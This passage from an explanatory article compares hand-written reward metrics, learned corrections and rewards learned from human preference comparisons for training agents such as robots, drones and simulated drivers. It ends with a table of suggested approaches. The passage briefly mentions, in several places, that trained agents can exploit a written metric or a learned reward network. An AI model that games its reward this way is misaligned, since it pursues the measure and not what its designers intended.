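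A written metric is also easier to correct later. The designer changes a weight and rescores the stored pairs, whereas correcting a network means collecting more comparisons, fitting it again and checking that nothing else has changed. In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues used simulated preferences to fine-tune a reward network learned from demonstrations, but the robot's success rate stalled at 20 per cent. When they froze the network and added a separate correction, the rate reached 100 per cent. A separate correction is also easy to remove. McKinney and colleagues found that new agents can fail when trained on a reused learned reward.

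### When a written metric gets in the way

Starting from a written metric is a disadvantage if the metric omits something people care about and the designer can adjust only its weights. The original four-drive metric, for example, omits braking. A correction term can help if it receives the full record of the drive, including the pedal positions, because it can then detect braking without anybody defining an attribute for it. If the record doesn't contain the information, learning a reward from scratch will fail too.

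Any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, so in principle every proxy can be repaired. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this to save judgements only when the correction is simpler than the whole reward. For merging traffic, the correction mostly has to penalise blocking the ramp. If a designer instead reused the drone's reward for flying in a circle to teach it a figure of eight, the correction would have to cancel the old reward wherever the new path left the circle, then supply a reward for the rest of the path. Learning the new reward from scratch would probably be easier.

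A designer can check, without training an agent, whether the written metric adds anything to the comparisons. Using the same pairs, the designer fits one network alone and another as a correction to the written metric, then compares how well each predicts held-out judgements. If the network alone does as well, the written metric adds little. This check doesn't replace the test of training a new agent.

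### Choosing an approach

Some methods train the policy directly on preferences, without learning a reward. Muslimani and colleagues cite one by Hejna and colleagues (2024), which broadly makes the actions in preferred behaviour more likely and those in rejected behaviour less likely. This removes a stage of training and the separate reward network that an agent could exploit. But it leaves no metric to inspect, adjust or use to score another agent, so the only way to evaluate the policy is to judge its behaviour.

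The table lists suggested starting points for common situations. They are based on the evidence above and practical judgement, and no study has tested them as a set.

| Situation | Approach | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The attributes are right but the weights are wrong | Tune the weights by hand with TAC, or fit them with Soft-TAC | Acceptable risk, which ordinary pairs don't settle |
| A known, measurable outcome is missing | Add the attribute by hand | New misordered pairs |
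| The metric works for ordinary behaviour, but trained agents exploit it | Learn a correction, using comparisons with a reference policy | New exploits after retraining |
| People recognise good behaviour but can't define it | Learn a reward from comparisons throughout training | Short clips and qualities that judges can't see |
| Safety limits are clear but style is a matter of taste | Keep written terms for the limits and learn the style | A learned term that outweighs a safety penalty |
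| The written metric helps no more than starting from scratch | Discard it and learn from comparisons | The cost of collecting enough judgements |
| Only a few dozen judgements are available | Revise a simple metric by hand | Overfitting and weak final tests |
| Only the trained policy matters, and nobody needs to reuse the metric | Train the policy directly on preferences | No metric to inspect, so people must judge the behaviour itself |
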